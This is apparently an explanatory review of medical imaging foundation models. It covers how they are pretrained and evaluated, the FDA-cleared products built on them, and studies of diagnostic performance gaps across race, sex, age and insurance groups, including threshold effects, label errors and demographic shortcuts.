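# Safety and Reliability Problems of Medical Imaging Foundation Models: Bias, Explanation, Patient Privacy and Updating

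## What medical foundation models are and how they are tested

A medical imaging foundation model is a large neural network that developers first train on a broad collection of scans, microscope slides or photographs and then adapt to many clinical tasks. The first stage, called pretraining, uses most of the data and computing power. Adapting the model to a task can be as simple as fitting one short formula to labelled images. Companies have begun to sell radiology software built this way, and researchers test similar models on tissue slides, skin photographs and images of the retina.

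Most imaging AI in hospitals is narrower than a foundation model. A developer who wanted to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) would collect images that experts had labelled one at a time, and train a network for that finding alone. To detect rib fractures as well, the developer had to start from scratch, as the regulatory consultancy Innolitics explains in *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a survey of software sold as a medical device. Expert labelling is slow and expensive, and pretraining reduces the number of labels a developer needs for each new task. But TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), a press release on a Chinese review of the field, warns that a foundation model may still do worse than a single-task system in a clearly defined clinical setting.

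### Three kinds of pretraining

Self-supervised pretraining uses images alone and derives the training task from them. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of each image. Researchers at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London built RETFound, a masked autoencoder for retinal images. DINO methods train a network to give nearly the same output for different crops of one image. Microsoft's RAD-DINO applied this approach to chest X-rays. UNI, from a Harvard-affiliated hospital group, and Virchow2, from Paige and Microsoft, applied it to pathology slides.

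Pathology needs an extra step because one digitised slide can contain tens of thousands of image tiles. Xu, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data*, trained one network on single tiles with DINOv2 and a second on the sequence of tiles that makes up a slide. Their model, Prov-GigaPath, used 1.3 billion tiles from a US network of 28 cancer centres. The tiles came from a little over 30,000 patients, at about 46,000 tiles per patient, and the number of patients is a better guide than the number of tiles to how much human variety the training data contained. TranSpread makes the same point about image patches and video frames in general.

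Contrastive pretraining uses pairs, usually an image and its report. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and training pushes matching lists together and mismatched ones apart. Write $z_i$ for the list from image $i$ and $t_i$ for the list from its report, both scaled to length one. In a batch of $N$ pairs, the image's side of the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot t_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(z_i \cdot t_j / \tau)}$$

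The loss is small when the image lies much closer to its own report than to the other $N-1$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between reports that are almost equally close to the image. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) pretrained 22 encoders to compare training methods. For image-report pairs, they used batches of 256 and a temperature of 0.07. At that temperature, a report whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's counts about four times as much in the loss.

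A model trained on paired images and text can classify images without labelled examples. The user writes two phrases, such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", and the model picks the one that better matches the image. CheXzero, from researchers at Stanford and Harvard, did this for chest X-rays after training on one hospital's images and reports. Microsoft's BiomedCLIP covers far more kinds of image because it learned from about 15 million figures and captions in scientific papers, but those figures were selected for publication, unlike routine scans.

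Generative vision-language training attaches an image encoder to a language model and trains the two together to predict the next word of a text about the image. Developers usually start with a language model that already writes fluently and train it further on questions and answers. For LLaVA-Med, Microsoft researchers had GPT-4 write those questions and answers from the captions of biomedical figures. MedGemma, which Google released in 2025, builds on the company's open Gemma models. Anyone can download either model, which is a large part of why both appear so often in safety research. The three kinds of pretraining can also be combined. The image encoder inside a generative model has often had contrastive training first, and Xu and colleagues trained Prov-GigaPath contrastively with pathology reports after its self-supervised pretraining.

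### One X-ray, from pixels to an answer

Lotfinia and colleagues' software shrinks a frontal chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to RAD-DINO. RAD-DINO's own preparation step then enlarges the image to 518 by 518 pixels, which does not restore the detail lost in shrinking. The network, or encoder, divides the enlarged image into small square patches, combines information across them over many layers, and outputs a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a radiologist would name.

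Next comes the head, a small classifier for one finding. Lotfinia and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers $z$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

The encoder stays frozen, so only the 768 weights and the constant are learned from labelled images of pneumothorax. Detecting a second finding requires a second head on the same embedding. If the score is 0.31, the software classifies the X-ray as positive with a decision threshold of 0.25 and as negative with a threshold of 0.40. A developer can also fine-tune the model by continuing to train the encoder on the new task, which often improves accuracy but requires more labelled images.

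In a model such as MedGemma, the language model receives the encoder's output as a sequence of extra "words", followed by the user's question. It computes a probability for every possible next word, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until there is a sentence, such as "There is a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung." The user gets no score and has no threshold to adjust. Rewording the question can change the answer, and so can asking it twice if the software picks words partly at random. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, notes that models which only classify are generally considered reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them. Testers of generative models have to run each question more than once and decide how to grade free text.

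### Counting the errors

The usual performance measures come from comparing a model's output with a trusted diagnosis. The FDA (2026) published a summary of one such test, which the company Aidoc ran on software that flags urgent CT scans. The pneumothorax test used 280 scans, and three senior radiologists had determined that 134 of them showed the condition. Aidoc reported percentages at five thresholds, and the counts below are calculated from the percentages at three of those thresholds.

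| Threshold | Pneumothorax, flagged | Pneumothorax, missed | No pneumothorax, flagged | No pneumothorax, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 132 | 2 | 16 | 130 |
| Default | 127 | 7 | 6 | 140 |
| Highest | 119 | 15 | 2 | 144 |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with the finding that the model flags, here 127 of 134 at the default threshold, or 94.8%. The false positive rate is the share of scans without the finding that it flags, here 6 of 146, or 4.1%. Many papers instead give specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold finds five more cases but adds ten false alarms. With only 134 positive scans, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 89.5% to 97.9%.

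AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random scan with the finding scores higher than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not depend on the threshold. Aidoc's software reached 0.989 on a test with 134 × 146 = 19,564 such pairs, which means it ranked roughly 215 of them in the wrong order. When Xu and colleagues predicted five gene mutations from slides of one kind of lung cancer, Prov-GigaPath beat every competing model, but its average AUROC was 0.626, far too low to replace a genetic test. Even a good AUROC does not determine the error rates, since two patient groups can have the same AUROC and quite different error rates at one shared threshold.

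The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the condition is among the patients scanned. Nearly half of Aidoc's test scans showed a pneumothorax, and at the default threshold 127 of 133 flags were correct. If a hospital ran the same software on 1,000 scans, 20 of which showed a pneumothorax, then with the same sensitivity and false positive rate it would flag about 19 true cases and 40 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

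A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the finding is present. Of 100 scans that each score about 0.8, about 80 should have the finding. If only 50 do, the model is overconfident, even if it ranks scans very well. AUROC doesn't detect this problem because it depends only on ranking, so halving every score would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC. A model calibrated on a test set that is half positive will overstate the risk in a hospital where the finding is rare.

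### The datasets behind most of the research

Studies in this field repeatedly use four public collections of chest X-rays, each from one hospital. MIMIC-CXR holds images of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. CheXpert comes from Stanford's hospital in California, NIH ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health's research hospital in Maryland, and PadChest from a hospital near Alicante in Spain. The versions Lotfinia and colleagues used range from about 110,000 to 243,000 images. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include patients' recorded race and insurance, so most of what researchers know about race and chest X-ray models comes from two American hospitals. In pathology, the standard source is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which has about 30,000 tumour slides from many centres, mostly American.

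The labels in these collections are less reliable than labels agreed on by three radiologists. Software extracted most of the chest X-ray labels from written reports, and Lotfinia and colleagues, like many others, count a finding as absent if the report does not mention it. If a radiologist left out an old rib fracture because it did not matter that day, the X-ray is wrongly labeled as negative for fracture.

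A public test set may also contain images the model saw in pretraining. Lotfinia and colleagues matched their test images against the published list of RAD-DINO's pretraining images and found 114,625 of 125,992 (91%) on it. RAD-DINO was pretrained without labels, but its score on those images is still a poor predictor of its performance at a new hospital. To address this, they repeated part of the analysis without the encoders that had this overlap. Xu and colleagues used a stronger test for one task, evaluating Prov-GigaPath on 403 patients with colorectal cancer whose data postdated all the pretraining data. Performance held up, though the patients came from the same hospital network as the pretraining data.

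### One encoder under many products

A head receives only the embedding. If the encoder $f$ gives two different images $x$ and $x'$ the same embedding, then $h(f(x)) = h(f(x'))$ for every possible head $h$, and no amount of labelled data will let a head tell the images apart. If an encoder discards the signs of hairline fractures, no product built on its frozen output can detect them. Similarly, if the embedding carries traces of the scanner, each new head can learn to use them to predict the diagnosis.

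This could already happen with commercial products. In January 2026, the FDA cleared an Aidoc device that flags eleven abdominal and pelvic findings, from appendicitis to pelvic fracture. Aidoc states that it fine-tuned this device, the four-finding device described above, and an earlier device for tears in the aorta's wall from "a locked foundation model", meaning one that no longer changes. The wording suggests, but does not confirm, that all three share a single model, in which case sixteen findings would depend on it.

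A product does not always inherit its encoder's faults, though, because fine-tuning can repair them. Fine-tuning can also add new faults. Even a fault that appears in many products may not come from a shared encoder. Lotfinia and colleagues found similar gaps in false alarms between race groups whichever encoder they used, including an untrained one with random weights. An investigator who finds the same error in several products therefore has to test the encoder separately before concluding that it is the cause. This is hard for outsiders because the encoder is usually a trade secret. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) describes an FDA proposal to let developers of underlying models voluntarily file confidential information about them for the agency to consult.

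### What is in clinical use, and on what evidence

There is no official count of FDA-cleared devices that contain foundation models. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices but calls it incomplete, and has said only that it will explore ways to tag those that contain foundation models. By May 2026 the agency had cleared more than 1,500 AI devices. Innolitics searched its records up to that month and found the words "foundation model" in two summaries, both for Aidoc devices. Innolitics lists twelve more devices on weaker evidence, such as press releases. This longer list overcounts imaging foundation models, because three of the twelve devices analyse heart or pulse signals rather than images, and a fourth, Paige Prostate, uses an older design by Innolitics' own account.

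The newest addition is a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth, which marks four categories of suspected abnormality, including nodules and pneumothorax. It received FDA clearance in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The company says European customers already use the same underlying model in a product that analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

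These products detect or flag findings, and software that generates text is further from clinical use. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Since June, the FDA has given its "breakthrough" designation to two products that draft radiology reports, one from Aidoc (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026) and one from Harrison.ai, which announced it in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a developer closer contact with reviewers but does not permit sale. In August, the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

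Most of the evidence is retrospective, meaning that the model was tested on images from patients whose care was already over. Both Aidoc devices reached the market on tests of this kind, one using 772 scans and the other 1,769, each from six US sites. The company kept the test scans separate from the training scans, which is good practice. But it tested the software on its own, measuring how fast an alert arrived (within 50 seconds on average) and not whether doctors acted on it or patients did better. Clearance did not require more, since a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and Aidoc used its own earlier foundation-model device as the comparison. The software leaves every scan in the normal reading queue, which limits the harm from a missed finding.

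A prospective study enrols patients and then follows what happens to them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared up to December 5, 2025. Registered prospective trials existed for 34 of them, or 2.5%. Three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The share for foundation models alone is unknown, because Lunde counted all kinds of AI devices and the search ended a month before the first clearance whose summary names a foundation model.

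## Performance gaps between patient groups

Developers report sensitivity and AUROC as averages over everyone in the test set. A model can have a high average and still miss disease more often in women than in men, or in patients under 40 than in patients over 80. Researchers call such a difference a subgroup gap. It can arise in two ways that need different fixes, and readers cannot determine which one occurred from a study that reports only error rates.

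### Worse ranking, or the same ranking at a different threshold

Suppose a model scores chest X-rays for one finding. In group A, healthy patients' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and diseased patients' scores with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores are all 0.5 higher. Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC in both groups is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In group C, healthy patients' scores are distributed as in group A, but diseased patients' scores average only 1.5. The hospital uses a threshold of 1.16 for everyone.

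| Group | Mean score, healthy | Mean score, diseased | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The model misses 20 cases in group A and 9 in group B, but it raises about 111 false alarms in group A and 229 in group B, so it is hard to say which group is worse off. Raising group B's threshold to 1.66 gives it exactly group A's error rates. Changing the threshold can't do the same for group C, which needs a better model. Lowering its threshold to 0.66 raises sensitivity to 0.80 but doubles the false positive rate to 0.25.

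Ranking gaps like group C's do occur. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested ten COVID-19 detectors on NHS hospital data. AUROC was lower for women than for men, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the ten detectors.

### Underdiagnosis and the definitions of fairness

A common standard is equal opportunity, which requires the same sensitivity in every group. Equalized odds is stricter and requires the same false positive rate as well. With $Y$ for the true state (1 if the finding is present), $\hat{Y}$ for the model's call and $G$ for the group, it says

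$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } 1$$

Predictive parity requires that patients the model flags be equally likely to have the disease in every group. Calibration by group requires that the model's predicted risks match the observed disease rates within each group.

Equalized odds and equal positive predictive value are fairness standards that conflict when disease prevalence differs between patient groups. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.12 in two groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other have the disease, about 43% of the model's flags are correct in the first group and about 62% in the second. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that only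 a perfect classifier can meet both standards in this situation. Researchers therefore have to choose, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose to measure underdiagnosis.

Underdiagnosis means classifying a patient with a disease as healthy. Chest X-ray collections have a "no finding" label for images that show none of the listed diseases. A false positive on that label is an underdiagnosis rather than a false alarm. For a single disease, the underdiagnosis rate is 1 minus sensitivity. The argument for this measure comes from triage. If software mistakes one disease for another, a doctor still sees the patient and may correct the error, but a patient wrongly called healthy goes to the back of the queue.

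Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained conventional networks on three public collections and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. In the NIH collection, by contrast, men and patients over 80 were most affected, though the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

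The choice of measure can also change which group appears disadvantaged. Among patients the model classified as healthy, women were less likely to be ill than men, and younger patients were less likely to be ill than older ones. Younger patients are ill less often overall, so a "healthy" classification is more often correct for them, even though the model misses a larger share of those who are ill.

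Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. They took this as evidence that the models selectively call patients in these groups healthy, since noise alone would increase both errors. That interpretation is reasonable, but groups A and B differ in the same way even though the model ranks both equally well.

### CheXzero and three radiologists

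CheXzero learned without disease labels, which gave some reason to hope it would pick up less bias from labelling. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, and compared it with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero did about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.917 for a widened centre of the chest, 0.938 for fluid around the lung and 0.919 for lung opacity. But on all three findings, its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than the radiologists' average gaps, especially between White men and Black women.

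The number of Black women in that comparison must be small. Black patients account for 5.4% of CheXpert's images, so a test set with the same make-up would have about 36 images of Black patients. About half of those would show women, and fewer still would show any one finding. The reported p-values, some as small as $10^{-206}$, are a poor guide to how the gap would change with other patients. They probably come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as independent observations.

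The larger collections give steadier estimates. In MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied its training data, CheXzero wrongly classified women aged 18 to 40 as healthy about 20 percentage points more often than women over 80. Underdiagnosis was also more common in women than in men and in Black patients than in White patients, and it was substantially higher still in Black women. Of 48 findings in PadChest, 31 had a gap of more than 5 points between women and men, and 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between the youngest adults and those over 80. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, so CheXzero detected every tube in one age group and none in the other. However, one of those groups may have been tiny, since there were only 163 such images in total.

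Yang and colleagues (2025) also compared CheXzero with a conventional network that had nearly the same AUROC. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on the other four datasets, so training without labels did not reliably reduce these gaps.

All these gaps are differences in error rates at one threshold. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. They too found that groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. The gaps could therefore be like group B's, like group C's or a mixture of the two.

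### The same question across 13 encoders

Lotfinia and colleagues tried to separate the two. They took 13 public encoders, not including CheXzero, and fitted a head for each finding. This gave 117 chest X-ray models (nine encoders, 13 findings), eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma. Each model used one threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of positive images in a validation set.

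For a measure such as AUROC, they computed the difference between the best and the worst group:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \max_j \hat{m}_j - \min_j \hat{m}_j$$

This number is above zero even if the model treats all groups alike, because each group's value is an estimate from a limited number of patients. To measure how large a gap chance alone would produce, they drew 1,000 new test sets by sampling patients with replacement, including all of each sampled patient's images. In every new test set, they subtracted each group's original value from its new one, which removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only random scatter. A gap is significant if this scatter rarely produces one as large.

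Sampling patients rather than images matters because MIMIC-CXR's test set has about four similar images per patient. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. When they treated images as independent, 52% of the false positive gaps were still significant at the 5% level, compared with 5.2% when they used patients as the unit.

The results within the two hospitals that record race were as follows. Gaps in the false positive rate are in percentage points.

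| Race gaps within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Typical AUROC gap needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant false positive gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median false positive gap (expected by chance) | 11.8 (3.8) | 5.9 (2.9) |

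When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled data from the hospitals, 40 models had a significant race gap in AUROC. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Lotfinia and colleagues checked what their test could detect by adding random noise to the smallest group's scores. When the noise produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.042, the test detected it 25% of the time, and when the typical gap was 0.078, it did so 64% of the time. This check pooled patients from both hospitals, so a test within one hospital would miss more. A real AUROC gap of 0.04 between race groups in Boston could easily go undetected.

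An earlier study of data from the same two hospitals makes a large gap less likely, at least for two labels. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained one conventional network per hospital. For "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, AUROC was 0.85 for White patients, 0.86 for Asian patients and 0.85 for Black patients. The model wrongly classified 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays as clear, compared with 19% of White patients'. It also correctly identified a larger share of Black patients' clear X-rays, so Youden's J, which combines the two rates, was 0.55 in both groups.

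However, worse ranking may explain part of some performance gaps. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* cites a CheXpert analysis by Glocker's group in which J was 6.8–7.8% below the average across groups for women on "no finding", and 10.7–11.6% below it for Black patients on fluid around the lung. In the worked example, J falls only from 0.68 in group A to 0.66 in group B, and a moderate shift in scores would not usually lower it by 11%.

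Lotfinia and colleagues' main contribution to the debate is that much of what earlier work measured as underdiagnosis could come from the decision threshold, but their results do not show that underdiagnosis is absent or harmless. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, their models typically detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. The false positive rates were 13% and 28% respectively, so the models were more likely to call Hispanic patients healthy whether or not they were ill. Across all ages, the race gaps in sensitivity were not significant in either hospital, but sensitivity is calculated only from images that show the finding, and the smaller groups had few of these.

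The results for sex were similar. Gaps in the false positive rate were common in four of five collections, while AUROC gaps appeared only in PadChest, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight models detect an enlarged heart and had a higher AUROC for women than for men.

### Age and insurance

Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant age gaps in AUROC for 64 of the 117 models, and in the false positive rate for 116. Setting a separate threshold for each age band would not remove the AUROC gaps, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the task itself may be harder at some ages, in which case equal AUROCs are not a realistic goal. Age was also the largest source of disparity in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a conference abstract by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues that covers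 three foundation models and 1.3 million X-rays. Error rates differed between age groups by up to 30 percentage points.

Age differences explained most of the performance gaps between insurance groups. Among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, 81% of X-rays were taken at age 60 or older, compared with 28% among Medicaid patients. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared insurance groups within the same age band, the number of models with a significant AUROC gap fell from 59 to none, and the number with a significant false positive gap fell from 116 to 18. Part of that drop comes from lost statistical power, because splitting the patients by age leaves small groups. The median false positive gap fell only from 8.9 to 6.3 points, but the gap expected from chance alone rose from 2.0 to 5.4 points.

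### Skin, retina and pathology

Outside chest X-rays, the evidence is thinner. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant gap by skin type in any measure, but their test set had only 689 images of the darkest skin types (Fitzpatrick V and VI), and an AUROC gap typically had to reach 0.074 to count as significant. The same was true of race and ethnicity on retinal images, which included only 104 Hispanic patients. Age gaps were large, with a median difference in false positive rate of 32 percentage points on skin images and 42 on retinal images.

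*Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023), a glaucoma study using a single dataset, reports that wrong diagnoses affected women and people under 60 most. For pathology, Lotfinia and colleagues cite 2024 work by Vaidya and colleagues reporting demographic differences in misdiagnosis. Lotfinia's group did not test pathology encoders itself, so it remains unclear whether those differences come from ranking or from thresholds.

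### Where a threshold gap comes from

Under-representation is the most familiar explanation. A model trained on few images of Black patients may learn those images less well. That should mainly harm ranking, and the chest X-ray results offer little evidence that it explains the false positive gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained encoders on equal numbers of images from each race category, the median race gap within hospitals was 9.6 points, compared with 8.9 for encoders pretrained on the natural mix and 9.3 for the untrained encoder. But the heads still learned from unbalanced labelled data, so the experiment is evidence only against imbalance in the pretraining data as the cause.

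Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, a reply to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, stress differences in age and prevalence. In CheXpert, 7% of X-rays from White women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% from Black women under 40. Suppose a model estimates the probability that an X-ray $x$ from group $g$ is clear. By Bayes' rule,

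$$\log \frac{P(\text{clear} \mid x, g)}{P(\text{not clear} \mid x, g)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{clear}, g)}{P(x \mid \text{not clear}, g)} + \log \frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of clear X-rays in the group. The last term is −2.59 for the older White women and −1.32 for the younger Black women. Two images with equally strong evidence of disease therefore get scores that differ by about 1.26, which is a shift like group B's. The model needs some cue to the patient's age or race to make this adjustment, and X-rays contain such cues. The shifted scores are also the accurate probabilities, so a developer who removes the shift gives up calibration.

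Glocker and colleagues tested this explanation by resampling their test sets so that the race groups matched in age and prevalence. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate of Black patients on "no finding" fell from 25% to 21%, close to the 20% of White patients. Matching barely narrowed the gap for fluid around the lung, where Black patients' false positive rate rose from 15% to 16% and White patients' stayed at 22%.

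Label errors are harder to deal with. If radiologists missed disease more often in one group, some of that group's sick patients will be labeled healthy in the training data, and a model will learn to make the same mistake. The test labels contain the same errors, so a model that repeats them looks accurate, and correct detections of the missed disease count as false positives. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that a study cannot establish bias using such data, and that relabeling the images is the most effective remedy.

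Some label errors come from the software that extracts labels from radiology reports. In the conference abstract *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues used a language model instead of the usual rule-based program to label MIMIC-CXR's reports. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 8.5 to 6.8 percentage points with RAD-DINO and from 7.1 to 5.4 with a conventional network. Age gaps fell by 35–46%. Better label extraction can therefore narrow these gaps, but it cannot recover a disease that the radiologist did not record.

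The radiograph's view may matter too. Technicians often X-ray very ill patients from the front, in bed, and others from behind, standing up. If groups differ in how often they get each view, their scores can differ. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients with the same hospital, age band and view, they still found significant race gaps in false positives for 88 of 117 models, so these factors explain only part of the difference.

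### The dispute over group-specific thresholds

Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers who find a race gap to examine each group's threshold before retraining the model, but they did not test adjusting the thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued against separate thresholds, partly on practical grounds. Four race groups, two sexes, four age bands and three kinds of insurance make 96 combinations, many with too few patients to set a threshold reliably. Race is also partly a social category, and people may report it differently at different times.

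Patient records often omit the patient's demographic group. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OphMAE*, built a retinal foundation model using Florida eye-clinic data from 40,956 patients, and race and sex were missing for 24% of them. A hospital that used different thresholds for different groups would need a rule for such patients.

Their other objection concerns the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate over all possible thresholds. Two groups can have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate only at a point where their curves meet. To equalise both rates elsewhere, a developer would have to randomise some decisions and deliberately make the model worse for one group. This objection rules out thresholds as a way to close group C's gap, but it does not apply to groups A and B, whose curves coincide. Its practical importance depends on whether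 the real curves are as similar as Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest.

The disagreement is also one of principle. Bernhardt and colleagues see unequal error rates as the expected result of applying one threshold to groups with different prevalence, and accept recalibrated thresholds as a remedy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that prevalence does not excuse the gap, because a sick patient gains nothing from belonging to a group in which the disease is rare. They seem right, but their argument supports correcting the gap, which is hard to reconcile with their reluctance to adjust thresholds. If the labels themselves are biased, neither side's threshold would help, because the developer would be equalising the wrong error rates.

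Setting thresholds by something other than race avoids some of these problems. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by using a separate threshold for each radiograph view, a method hospitals can use without asking patients their race.

Vision-language models can also be corrected by changing the wording of the prompt. Yang and colleagues (2025) added the patient's group to CheXzero's prompts, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". The gaps shrank for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

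A model that answers in free text has no decision threshold to adjust, and its user may tell it the patient's race. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each presented with eight descriptions of race and sex. Newer models have since replaced all three. Because each case stayed the same across descriptions, differences in prevalence or image quality could not explain changes in accuracy. The study found ten significant differences between groups with basic prompts and none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

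### When a corrected model moves to another hospital

Developers can also reduce gaps during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 conventional networks on MIMIC-CXR with six methods. Some methods gave more weight to images from small or badly served groups, and others penalised the network if a second network could work out the patient's group from its embedding. Within MIMIC-CXR, standard training left a 20-point gap in missed cases of enlarged heart between the oldest and youngest adults, and the best methods closed it with little loss of AUROC. However, the fairer models tended to be less evenly calibrated across groups. The paper also warns of "leveling down", in which a method equalises performance across groups by making the model worse for everyone.

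They then tested the models on five other collections. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but models with small gaps in Boston did not reliably have small gaps elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weak in three more. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lung and age. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

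Moving a model to a new hospital can affect patient groups unequally. One model, trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no abnormal findings, had practically the same underdiagnosis rate for men and women at Stanford. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving the women's rate 3.2 points higher than the men's.

A group-specific threshold can fail in the same way. In the worked example, raising group B's threshold to 1.66 cancels a shift of 0.5. Suppose that at a second hospital, with other scanners and a different mix of patients, group B's scores are only 0.1 higher than group A's. The model would then detect 67% of group B's cases and 80% of group A's, so the correction would have caused underdiagnosis in a group that had none. A hospital that adopts a corrected model needs to check the thresholds on its own patients, with enough patients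 in each group to estimate the error rates.

Developers rarely have data from the hospitals where their model will be used, so Yang and colleagues (2024) also looked for a way to choose among models using only data from the training hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and attribute, the models whose embeddings contained the least information about age, sex and race had smaller gaps on average than the models with the smallest gap at the training hospital.

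## Demographic signals in the image and their use as shortcuts

A simple explanation of that last result combines three claims that need separate evidence: models encode demographic information in their embeddings, use it to diagnose, and treat some groups worse as a result. Yang and colleagues (2024) adopt this explanation in a heading, which states that encoding attributes "leads to fairness gaps". Encoding means that a new head, fitted to the frozen embedding, can predict a patient's race, sex or age. Use means that the diagnostic head's scores depend on that information. Harm means that some patients get worse diagnoses because of that use. Anyone who calls race a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease) is claiming at least that the model uses it.

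### Why encoding does not prove use

Medical imaging models often encode race, and their error rates often differ by race. These two findings do not establish that a model diagnoses partly by race, though they are commonly used to argue that it does.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first, $z_1$, measures signs of fluid around the lung. The second, $z_2$, differs between Black and White patients and has nothing to do with fluid. The diagnostic head uses $z_1$ alone as its score. A second head trained to predict race will succeed, because it can put all its weight on $z_2$. Now suppose that White patients at this hospital are older, and that ageing slightly raises $z_1$ in people without fluid. White patients will then have more false positives. Race can be predicted from this embedding and error rates differ by race, yet replacing every patient's $z_2$ with a random number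 would not change any diagnosis.

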